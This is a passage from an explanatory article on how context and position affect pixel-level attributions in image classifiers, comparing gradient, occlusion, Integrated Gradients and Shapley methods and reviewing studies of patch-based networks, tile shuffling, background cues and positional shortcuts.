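# Spatial context in image classifiers and the faithfulness of pixel-level attributions

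## Pixels, context and attribution

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. An algorithm tunes the constants in this arithmetic, called weights, on labelled example images. Nobody can follow such a chain by eye, so since the early 2010s researchers have built attribution methods to help. An attribution is a number given to one pixel or region of an image, meant to measure how much it contributed to the classifier's score for a class. An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heat map, displays these numbers as a picture.

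A pixel rarely contributes anything by itself. A mid-grey dot can belong to a dog's eye, a shadow or a stretch of road, depending on the pixels around it and its position in the frame. Here, context means everything in the image other than the pixel under discussion, plus that pixel's position. An attribution map has only one number per pixel to represent effects that many pixels produce together.

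### How a classifier combines pixels

A computer represents a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and an attribution method has to find a contribution for each, as Abhishek and Kamath note in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022).

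The convolutional network, the older of the two main kinds of classifier, processes an image in small windows. It does this with filters, which are small blocks of weights. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) gives the example of a filter 5 by 5 pixels wide, with which a unit in the first layer reads a 5 × 5 × 3 block of the input. The unit multiplies each of those 75 numbers by its weight and adds up the products. The filter then moves to the next position, where the network repeats the calculation with the same weights. This operation is called convolution. A nonlinear step follows, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The resulting grid is the input to the next layer, which has its own filters.

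The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input image that can influence it. With 3 × 3 filters, it is 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and 7 after three. Each extra layer widens the field by a fixed amount, while subsampling (for example, keeping only every second position) multiplies its width, as Luo, Li and colleagues explain in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017). In a deep network, the receptive fields of the last units can cover the whole image.

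Some pixels in a unit's receptive field influence it much more than others. Luo and colleagues analysed a simple case with a one-dimensional image, filters two pixels wide, all weights equal to one, and no ReLU. A unit four layers up has a receptive field of five pixels, and the number of paths from each pixel to the unit is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, so the middle pixel counts six times as much as those at the ends. With more layers, the profile approaches a bell curve whose width grows only with the square root of the depth, so the pixels with most of the influence fill a shrinking fraction of the receptive field. They proved this for linear networks, and for ReLU networks only under simplifying assumptions. With ReLUs, a pixel's influence also varies from image to image. If the weighted sum under a filter is negative, the ReLU outputs zero, and small changes to the pixels there don't affect that output.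 Because the sum includes neighbouring pixels, changing them can switch a pixel's influence on a unit on or off while the pixel itself stays the same.

At the top, the network turns its last grid into one raw score per class, the logit. A function named softmax converts the logits $S_c$ into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Attribution methods commonly work on the logit, a class's raw score before the softmax. A class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, so Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits to generate images typical of a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

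The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into square patches instead of sliding a window over it. At 16 × 16 pixels per patch, a 224 × 224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned matrix converts the 768 numbers of each patch into a vector called a token. The network then adds a position embedding to each token, which is a learned vector specific to that patch's position in the grid. Without position embeddings, the network would treat the patches as an unordered set. The sequence also includes one extra token that doesn't correspond to any patch, and the network computes its logits from that token's final state.

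Tokens exchange information through attention. From each token the network computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares every query with every key, and softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $D$ is the length of a query. The output for each token is a weighted average of all the values, which the network adds to the token's existing representation. The attention weights in $A$ are computed from the image, whereas a convolutional filter has the same weights for every image. How much one patch contributes to another therefore depends on the content of both and, through the softmax, on every other patch.

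Attention can span the whole image in a single layer. To see whether trained networks use this ability, Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance in the image over which each attention unit, or "head", gathered information, which they compare to receptive field size. Some heads in the lowest layers already attended to most of the image. Others attended to nearby regions, somewhat like early convolutions, and the average distance grew with depth. The networks also learned similar position embeddings for neighbouring patches and for patches in the same row or column, although this structure was not built in.

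### Five formulas

Let $S(x)$ be the logit of the class in question and $x_i$ the value of pixel $i$, ignoring colour. Most methods also need a baseline $x'$, an image that represents "nothing there". It is often plain black, and the choice has large consequences. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution relative to a baseline as a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction. The definition doesn't specify what "contribution" means, and methods define it differently.

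The cheapest answer is the gradient,

$$a_i = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the logit changes when pixel $i$ changes a little and everything else stays put. One backward pass through the network yields it for all pixels at once. Simonyan and colleagues built their saliency maps from its absolute value, taking the largest across the three colours. A known weakness is saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although going from a baseline of 0 to the actual input took the output from 0 to 1.

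Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses an investment example to explain why one might multiply the gradient by the input. Investing $x_1$ and $x_2$ dollars in two assets yields a final capital of $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, show that the next dollar should go into the second asset. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first produced 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars, which only the product of gradient and input shows.

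Occlusion skips derivatives and removes the pixel:

$$a_i = S(x) - S(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

An early experiment in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered up portions of the image, not single pixels, and recorded how the classifier's output changed.

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

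$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral. Averaging avoids the problem of saturation because the path includes the region where the score changes as well as the region where it is flat. It also guarantees completeness, meaning that the attributions of all pixels add up to $S(x) - S(x')$.

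The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the joint winnings of a team among its members. Let $v(R)$ be the logit when the pixels in the set $R$ have their true values and all the others have baseline values. Then

$$a_i = \sum_{R \not\ni i} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(R \cup \{i\}) - v(R)\big]$$

The bracket is what pixel $i$ adds to the set $R$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $R$ come before $i$ when all $n$ pixels are added in random order. A Shapley value is therefore a pixel's average contribution over all possible orders, and it too satisfies completeness. Exact computation quickly becomes impractical because the number of sets doubles with each additional pixel. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at about 20 features. For images, people instead sample orders at random or treat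 each superpixel (a small connected region of similar pixels) as one feature.

### Two pixels and an edge

Two neighbouring pixels are enough to show what context does to these formulas. Let the score be the strength of the edge between them:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = |x_1 - x_2|$$

This is a miniature convolutional network with two filters. One computes $x_1 - x_2$ and the other computes $x_2 - x_1$. Each result goes through a ReLU, and the network adds the two outputs to get an edge score. In both images below, $x_1$ is mid-grey (0.5). Its neighbour $x_2$ is dark (0.2) in one image and bright (0.8) in the other, and the edge score is 0.3 in both cases.

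With the dark neighbour, $x_1$ is the brighter side of the edge, so brightening it strengthens the edge and its gradient is +1. With the bright neighbour, $x_1$ is the darker side, so brightening it weakens the edge and its gradient is −1. The sign changes even though the pixel's value, its position and the score are the same, because the bright neighbour turns one ReLU off and the other on. A saliency map made from absolute values would not show this sign change, since it gives 1 in both cases.

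The Shapley value with a black baseline takes two orders of arrival. In the dark-neighbour image, if $x_1$ arrives first the score goes from 0 to 0.5, a gain of 0.5. If it arrives second, the score goes from 0.2 (the neighbour against black) to 0.3, a gain of 0.1. The average is 0.3. In the bright-neighbour image, $x_1$ again adds 0.5 when it arrives first. Arriving second, it takes the score from 0.8 down to 0.3, a change of −0.5, and the average is 0. The other methods need only substitution:

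| Method (black baseline where one is needed) | $x_1 = 0.5$ | its neighbour $x_2 = 0.2$ | $x_1 = 0.5$ | its neighbour $x_2 = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Gradient × input | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Occlusion | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

In the bright-neighbour image, occlusion gives both pixels a negative attribution, as if both counted against an edge that is plainly there. This result is odd, but the arithmetic is right, because blackening either pixel makes the other contrast with black more strongly than the two contrasted with each other.

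The Shapley zeros need care too. In the bright-neighbour image $x_1$ gets 0, yet blackening it would raise the score from 0.3 to 0.8. The zero is the average of +0.5 and −0.5. Another way to see it is through the interaction, the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate ones. Against black, $x_1$ alone produces 0.5 and $x_2$ alone produces 0.8, which would make 1.3. Together they produce 0.3. The interaction is −1.0, and the Shapley value charges half of it to each pixel: 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for $x_1$ and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for $x_2$. For this function and a black baseline the whole score always goes to the brighter pixel, though an edge belongs no more to its bright side than to its dark one. (A white baseline would give it all to the darker pixel.)

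A linear classifier, by contrast, has one fixed weight for each position in the image. Simonyan and colleagues start from such a model, $S(x) = w^{\top}x + b$. If the weight at some position is 2, a grey value of 0.5 there contributes 1 to the logit, whatever surrounds it. With a black baseline, gradient times input, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all return the same $w_i x_i$. The parameters of a linear model themselves serve as attributions, as *Robust Explainability* (2021) points out, but those of a nonlinear network do not.

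If a score is a sum of separate curves, one per pixel, a pixel's position and value determine its contribution, however nonlinear the curves are. Nonlinearity alone therefore does not break the scheme. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) studies a classifier of a single feature whose output rises with the square of that feature. Increasing the feature lowers the output when the feature is negative and raises it when the feature is positive. No single sign is right everywhere, but the feature's value determines which sign applies. The edge score is not additive, so knowing that a pixel at a given position has the value 0.5 is not enough to determine its role; one also has to know the neighbour's value.

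No formula can give $x_1$ and $x_2$ attributions that predict the effect of every removal in the dark-neighbour image, because one number per feature leaves too few degrees of freedom. Blackening $x_1$ alone lowers the score by 0.1, blackening $x_2$ alone raises it by 0.2, and blackening both lowers it by 0.3. The attributions would have to be 0.1 and −0.2, which sum to −0.1, and also add up to 0.3. Ancona and colleagues generalise this with a property called "Sensitivity-n", which an attribution method satisfies if, for every set of $n$ features, the attributions in the set add up to the change in output when those features are removed. They proved that none of the methods they compared, which include gradient times input, occlusion and Integrated Gradients, satisfies it for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly.

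Choosing an attribution method means choosing which facts to preserve. Occlusion preserves the effect of removing each input on its own, while Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value preserve the total but divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar difference between the latter two for the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and called a preference for either "somewhat subjective". Attributions also differ in large models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

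### Faithful, coherent, convincing

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution map reflects what the classifier computed. It is separate from plausibility, which is how well the map matches human expectations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) makes this distinction for natural language processing and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people will act on it. A third property is spatial coherence, which a map has if its scores form connected regions that follow structures in the image rather than scattered points, and which one can check without running the classifier.

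Potyka and colleagues propose that for scores to be faithful, a small increase in a feature should raise the output if its score is positive and lower it if its score is negative. They add a stricter version, in which small changes in output must be proportional to the scores, and prove that for differentiable classifiers only the gradient satisfies it. By their standard, the +1 and −1 in the edge example are exactly right. Occlusion fails because it gives the bright neighbour −0.2, although making that pixel slightly brighter would strengthen the edge. Yet −0.2 is the correct value for the effect of painting the pixel black. The standard favours the gradient to some extent because it defines influence as the effect of tiny changes.

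The same goes for part of their evidence. On three tabular datasets, they ranked the features of a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, by weight and compared the ranking with each method's scores. The gradient matched perfectly, while SHAP, a widely used software package for estimating Shapley values, had rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.27. But a Shapley value depends on how far a feature lies from its baseline as well as on its weight, so a low correlation with the weights alone is weak evidence against SHAP. It seems safer to state which kind of change an attribution is faithful to, whether a nudge, a removal or a replacement. For language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which different tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions.

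An attribution map's coherence can come from sources other than the classifier, including the measurement method, post-processing and the image itself. When Ancona and colleagues occluded the same photograph with grey squares of several sizes, the attributions concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. XRAI, a method that Sarpong and Commey describe, computes Integrated Gradients, then adds up the pixel scores inside each segment of the image and divides by the segment's area. This post-processing makes the map easier to read but leaves the underlying attribution unchanged. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's score by its brightness, so the image's own structure can appear in the map. Some maps get their clean outlines almost entirely from the image. For example, guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back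 through the network, produces much the same map when researchers replace the trained weights with random ones.

A coherent map may still be right, because objects are connected and a classifier that recognises them might well draw on connected regions. Ancona and colleagues compared two maps for a small convolutional network classifying a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit. Occluding one pixel at a time gave a more scattered map without that patch. The tidier map looks more convincing, because a person would cite the hole in the middle as evidence for a zero. The researchers then set pixels to zero one by one, in order of their rank on each map. At first, following the scattered map's ranking changed the score faster, but after about 20 removals the pixels from the tidier map had the larger effect. They take this to mean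 that occlusion captures what each pixel does in isolation, while Integrated Gradients captures more of what pixels do together. The removal test showed that the tidier map reflected something real about the network, which nobody could have known from the map's appearance.

An implausible map may be a mistake by the attribution method, or it may correctly show what the classifier used. The chapter *Saliency Maps*, from the online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, shows a photograph of a dog beside a book, which a standard network classified as a greyhound with a probability of 35%. Grad-CAM, a method that takes its map from the last convolutional layer, highlighted only the book. The method could have failed, or the network could have used the book, and neither the map nor a person's idea of where the greyhound is can show which happened. Distinguishing the two requires a classifier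 or an image for which it is already known which pixels can affect the classification.

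## Classifiers limited to small patches, and images with their parts shuffled

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNet, a network that scores small patches of an image separately and adds up the results. We therefore know in advance which pixels can affect each patch's score. Brendel and Bethge trained BagNet on ImageNet, the usual benchmark for image classifiers, which contains 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its accuracy there gives a first estimate of how much of a pixel's surroundings a classifier needs.

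### Adding up patch scores

BagNet is a modified ResNet-50, a common convolutional network with 50 layers. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of the 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which read a single position and so do not widen the receptive field. In the three versions they trained, a unit in the last convolutional layer has a receptive field 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network computes 2,048 numbers from each patch of that size, and a linear classifier turns them into one score per class. The logit of class $c$ is the average of these scores over all $M$ patches $p_1, \dots, p_M$:

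$$S_c(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} s_c(p_m)$$

Patch $m$ therefore contributes $s_c(p_m)/M$ to the logit, whatever the rest of the image contains. If a patch is removed by leaving its score out of the sum, occlusion and the Shapley value both return exactly this number, because the patch adds the same amount whatever order the patches are added in. Painting the patch grey doesn't remove its score, because BagNet scores grey patches too, and it also changes the scores of neighbouring patches that overlap it.

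The attribution is exact only for whole patches. Dozens of nonlinear layers combine up to 33 × 33 = 1,089 pixels into each patch's score, and dividing that score among the pixels is the same problem as dividing the edge score between two pixels.

Classifiers that see only small patches can still label many ImageNet images correctly. Top-5 accuracy, in the table below, counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring ones, so guessing would achieve 0.5%. The figures for the two larger patch sizes come from Brendel and Bethge, and the one for the smallest comes from Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*. The top-1 figures, which count only the highest-scoring class, come from Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape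 Processing Across Vision Models*.

| Patch width | Share of a 224 × 224 image | Top-5 accuracy | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 0.16% | 70.0% | 41.4% |
| 17 pixels | 0.58% | 80.5% | 55.1% |
| 33 pixels | 2.2% | 87.6% | 61.3% |

BagNet with 17-pixel patches is as accurate as AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in image recognition in 2012, even though AlexNet can combine information from the whole image.

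BagNet's maps also show that a correct attribution can look odd. Some of the strongest evidence for the tench, a large fish, came from patches of fingers against a greenish background, because anglers in ImageNet photographs hold the fish up. BagNet misclassified a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because of patches showing the green edges of sliced cucumber. With an ordinary network, such odd maps might mean that the attribution method had failed. But BagNet's class scores are computed directly from the patch evidence in its maps, so the fingers did contribute to the tench score.

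Even an exact heat map can suggest more precision than the classification needs. Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch score of the 33-pixel version with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. For some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of the original. The number of patches that support a class apparently matters more than the strength of each patch's support, which is what the map's colours show.

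The same design works on some medical images. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes a network that cuts a 512 × 512 chest X-ray into 64 × 64 patches, scores each one separately and averages the logits. It matched a network that used the whole X-ray on every condition tested except pneumonia. In one X-ray that it wrongly classified as showing a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the map of patch scores followed a chest tube, which is used to treat the condition.

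### Do ordinary networks add up patches too?

BagNet's accuracy shows that local evidence can suffice. It doesn't show that an ordinary network, free to combine distant parts, works in the same way. Brendel and Bethge tested this by masking. Let $\delta_i$ be the change to the image that replaces patch $i$ with its average colour. If distant patches do not interact, the effect of all the changes together equals the sum of their separate effects:

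$$S(x) - S\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big[S(x) - S(x + \delta_i)\big]$$

For BagNet, the equation holds exactly when the masked patches are further apart than the width of its receptive field. For other networks, Brendel and Bethge divided the image into a grid and masked every second patch in every second row, about a quarter of the image. They measured the correlation between the two sides of the equation, then repeated this with other patch sizes.

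VGG-16, an older network with 16 layers, showed few interactions between parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks, such as ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, showed stronger ones. The test probably misses some interactions, because the correlation can be perfect even if masking parts together always has half the effect of masking them separately and adding up the results. It would therefore overlook uniform saturation, in which each further mask matters less.

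They also used BagNet's maps to choose which parts of an image to hide from other networks. Masking the 100 highest-ranked patches of 8 × 8 pixels on the 17-pixel BagNet's map, about 13% of the image, lowered VGG-16's average probability for its leading class to 0.15. Choosing the patches by Integrated Gradients, computed on VGG-16 itself, lowered it only to 0.25. For ResNet-50, the corresponding figures were 0.26 and 0.49. Patches that matter to BagNet evidently matter to these networks too, and BagNet's map located them better than Integrated Gradients, a standard attribution method, did.

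The last experiment used texture synthesis to scramble whole images. The algorithm measures how strongly each pair of filters in a network's hidden layers responds together, summed over all positions, and generates a new image with the same statistics. Small pieces of the original, such as fur, an eye or the spoke of a wheel, reappear in new places, and the overall shape is lost. People find many of these images hard to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. This is strong evidence about VGG-16 but weak evidence about other networks, because the algorithm does not work with ResNet and DenseNet architectures.

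### Texture, shape and the size of a tile

By then a dispute had begun over whether convolutional networks recognise objects by texture or by shape. In an influential experiment, Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. Networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify these images by texture, whereas people tended to classify them by shape.

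Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that the repainted images do not isolate texture. The texture class covers the background as well as the object, and pieces of its contours survive the repainting. The human participants had also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time instead of setting the cues against each other. To suppress shape, they cut the image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the tiles. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges. They removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. They then rescaled accuracy so that 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is the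 accuracy on intact images.

For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the mean over the 1,000 classes was 0.24 after shuffling and 0.62 after smoothing. Shuffling did more damage than smoothing in 88% of the classes. The exceptions included corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts.

Tile size explains most of the apparent conflict between this result and BagNet, which classifies well while ignoring how patches are arranged. A 6 × 6 grid on a 224-pixel image gives tiles about 37 pixels wide. Only about 2% of the possible 33-pixel windows fit inside a single tile, compared with about 37% of 17-pixel windows and 65% of 9-pixel ones. Shuffling cuts through the rest and joins each piece to unrelated content. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches would therefore lose nearly all of its original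 evidence, even though it ignores their arrangement. We should expect accuracy to fall steeply under this kind of shuffling for any network that relies on features about 30 pixels wide.

Results from coarser shuffling fit this reading. Burgert and colleagues also used a 3 × 3 grid, with tiles about 75 pixels wide, on 800 images in 16 broad categories. This grid destroys an object's overall layout but preserves many more local features than a 6 × 6 grid. The ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy with the 3 × 3 grid, compared with 28% with the 6 × 6 grid.

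Smoothing leaves most of what a BagNet patch contains. A bilateral filter removes only the fine grain and keeps the outline of an eye or a beak. Burgert and colleagues measured separately how much texture and shape each manipulation left in 800 ImageNet images. Shuffling left all of the texture and 18% of the shape, while smoothing left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape. The comparison of 0.24 with 0.62 is therefore between removing most of the shape and removing about half of the texture. A Gaussian blur, which removes more texture but also more shape, led to similar results across their datasets, so this imbalance is less worrying but still a problem.

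The two groups also use the word "texture" differently. Texture synthesis preserves statistics of small features, including contours, and Burgert and colleagues call much of this local shape. Both sets of results can be true if older convolutional networks rely mainly on structures up to a few dozen pixels across and much less on how these fit together into an object.

Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges. When Burgert and colleagues pasted only the grid lines from an image shuffled in 8 × 8 tiles onto the intact image, the ResNet-50's score dropped considerably, to 0.54. The full shuffle lowered it to 0.07.

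Another part of the loss may arise because the network never saw shuffled images in training. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a ResNet-50 learned to identify which generator had made an image, with shuffled images in both training and testing. Its accuracy was 99.4% with 32-pixel tiles and 92.5% with 8-pixel tiles. That task may depend on finer details than object recognition does, but the result suggests that a loss under shuffling doesn't always mean information was destroyed.

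Training matters as well as architecture. On the 16 categories, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle, more than twice as much as the version with basic training. People kept 76%. But some modern recipes hide or mix parts of the training images, so the improvement may partly come from training on similarly altered images.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, showed that convolutional networks choosing among all 1,000 classes recognise only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in the repainted images. A preference computed from such low accuracies is not very informative, and a network with accuracies of 8% and 2% gets the same ratio as one with 80% and 20%. They also criticised Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for low-level texture. On their own benchmark of cleaner images,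 convolutional networks recognised 46% of shapes and 63% of textures. But the shapes come from ten classes and the textures from ten others, so differences between the classes may explain part of the gap.

### Rearranging parts without cutting them

Doshi and colleagues found a way to change only the arrangement of an image's parts. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that form one object, such as a wolf, in one order and another object, such as an elephant, in a second order. Neither picture looks shuffled. A network passes only if it classifies both pictures of a pair correctly, which would happen about 1% of the time if it guessed among the nine categories.

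The three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so features at the seams between tiles do not reveal the answer. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Of two vision transformers with the same size and nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, one trained on class labels scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, trained to match images with captions, scored 77.8%. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of whether a network uses the arrangement of parts. The style of the pictures, which are paintings in black on a grey background, may partly explain the low scores, but SigLIP scored well on pictures in the same style.

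Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention in single layers of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels that scored 61.1%. Performance collapsed when each patch could exchange information only with patches at most two steps away, most of all when they restricted the middle layers. It barely changed when they blocked those near neighbours and left the distant ones. An attribution to one patch of such a network is therefore an attribution to a representation that distant patches helped to form.

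Convolutional networks can learn to use arrangement when classifying the images requires it. In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) avoided cut edges by scrambling the network's features instead of the image's pixels. They first trained a base network with a small receptive field, between 11 and 95 pixels wide, and froze it. They then trained a second network to classify images from the base network's grid of features. Moving these features to random positions leaves each one intact and destroys only the spatial relations between them.

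The researchers tested ImageNet, colour photographs of animals in 50 classes, and black-and-white sketches in 125 classes. Scrambling features at test time lowered accuracy greatly on the sketches, less on ImageNet and little on the animals. Sketches have no fur or stripes, so a short stretch of line means nothing without the lines around it. Accuracy fell much less when the researchers scrambled features only among neighbouring positions, which suggests that the broad layout mattered most and that the scrambling operation itself did little harm.

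The differences between classes were as large as those between collections. Farahat and colleagues divided each class's score after scrambling by its score before. With the 11-pixel base network, this ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 on ImageNet. Scores barely fell for zebra, rapeseed and brain coral, which have distinctive surfaces, but fell sharply for water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart. Zebra was also among the classes that held up well under tile shuffling, a quite different manipulation, in the experiments of Burgert and colleagues.

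Some classes were sensitive to the arrangement of features, but mainly when the base network had a small receptive field. With a wider field, one feature captures more of a tower, so the arrangement matters less. Even for sketches, widening the field beyond 47 pixels, or about 4% of the image's area, brought little gain. Farahat and colleagues found no sign that their networks used an object's global shape. How much context a pixel needs therefore depends on the class. The same network may classify a patch of stripes with almost no surrounding context but require more for a patch of steel girder.

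### Classifying crops from the corners of photographs

Small patches that show little of the object can also be informative. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) trained four convolutional networks on each of eight collections of plant photographs, most of them agricultural. They then tested the networks, without retraining, on 20 × 20 patches taken from the four corners and the centre and enlarged to the normal input size. The corners mostly show soil, sky, shadows or other vegetation, though the centre may include some of the plant. The table gives accuracies averaged over the four networks and, for the patches, over the five locations.

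| Dataset | Guessing | Whole image | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 50.0% | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepWeeds | 11.1% | 68.1% | 51.7% |
| OpenSprayer | 50.0% | 93.4% | 70.2% |
| Cassava | 20.0% | 71.3% | 33.6% |
| Sugarcane | 9.1% | 77.5% | 16.9% |
| PlantVillage | 6.7% | 87.5% | 12.9% |
| Oxford-102 | 0.98% | 86.2% | 1.7% |
| PlantDoc | 3.7% | 44.0% | 3.7% |

Patch accuracy was higher than guessing on six datasets, and by more than ten percentage points on the first four. The most striking rows are the least trustworthy because if one class makes up half of a dataset, a network that gives that answer for every patch is right half the time without using the patch.

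Dalal and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the first four datasets with equal numbers of images per class. The DeepWeeds result fell to about chance. On WeedCrop, two of the four networks dropped to 50% accuracy with an average precision of 25%, exactly what a network would score by always giving the same answer on two balanced classes. The other two stayed above chance, as did some of the networks on Cassava and all four on OpenSprayer, a collection of aerial and field photographs for deciding where to spray weeds. OpenSprayer provides the most solid evidence for background cues, while the 91.1% for WeedCrop is mostly an effect of class frequencies.

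The OpenSprayer result shows that the networks learned something in training that lets them classify images from small patches of ground. We can't tell from it how much they rely on this when the weed is in view, but swapping the backgrounds while keeping the plants could test that. Some patches may also contain weeds, since the researchers took them from fixed positions without checking where the plants were.

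A low patch score also does not show that a network ignores the background. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained on eight background pixels from PlantVillage photographs reached 49% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for guessing. The backgrounds therefore contain plenty of information about the class, yet networks trained on whole images scored only 12.9% on patches from the dataset. The networks may not have learned to use the background, or an enlarged 20-pixel patch may look too unlike a photograph for them to apply what they learned.

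The same researchers tried to identify what hidden units respond to in such patches. Measures of edges and texture gave the most reliable matches, but datasets with higher patch accuracy did not have more such matches. It is still unknown which features of the ground the OpenSprayer networks respond to.

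## Classes decided by where things are in the image

An object's position in the image can reveal its class, just as the soil behind a plant can. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) built a small dataset of black images, 32 by 32 pixels, each with one red and one green square 4 pixels wide. The red square is to the left of the green one in class 1 and to the right in class 2. But in the 2,000 training images, the squares are also near the top of the image in class 1 and near the bottom in class 2. A network can therefore classify every training image correctly by using either the intended rule, based on the left-right order of the squares, or the accidental one, based on how high they are in the image.

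The network had four convolutional layers followed by global max pooling, which keeps only each filter's largest response across the image. Kayhan and van Gemert tested it on new images with the squares in the usual places, and on copies with class 1 at the bottom and class 2 at the top. They also varied the padding, the values that stand in for missing pixels when a filter reaches past the edge of the image. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

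| Padding | Positions as in training | Top and bottom swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None (filters stay inside the image) | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zeros, the usual kind | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular (pixels from the opposite side) | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full (a wider border of zeros) | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so 0.2% means the network had learned to separate top from bottom and made almost no use of the order of the colours.

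### How the border reveals position

This network can use position because the image has edges. Away from the edges, moving an object moves a convolutional filter's response but does not change the largest response, because the filter has the same weights everywhere.

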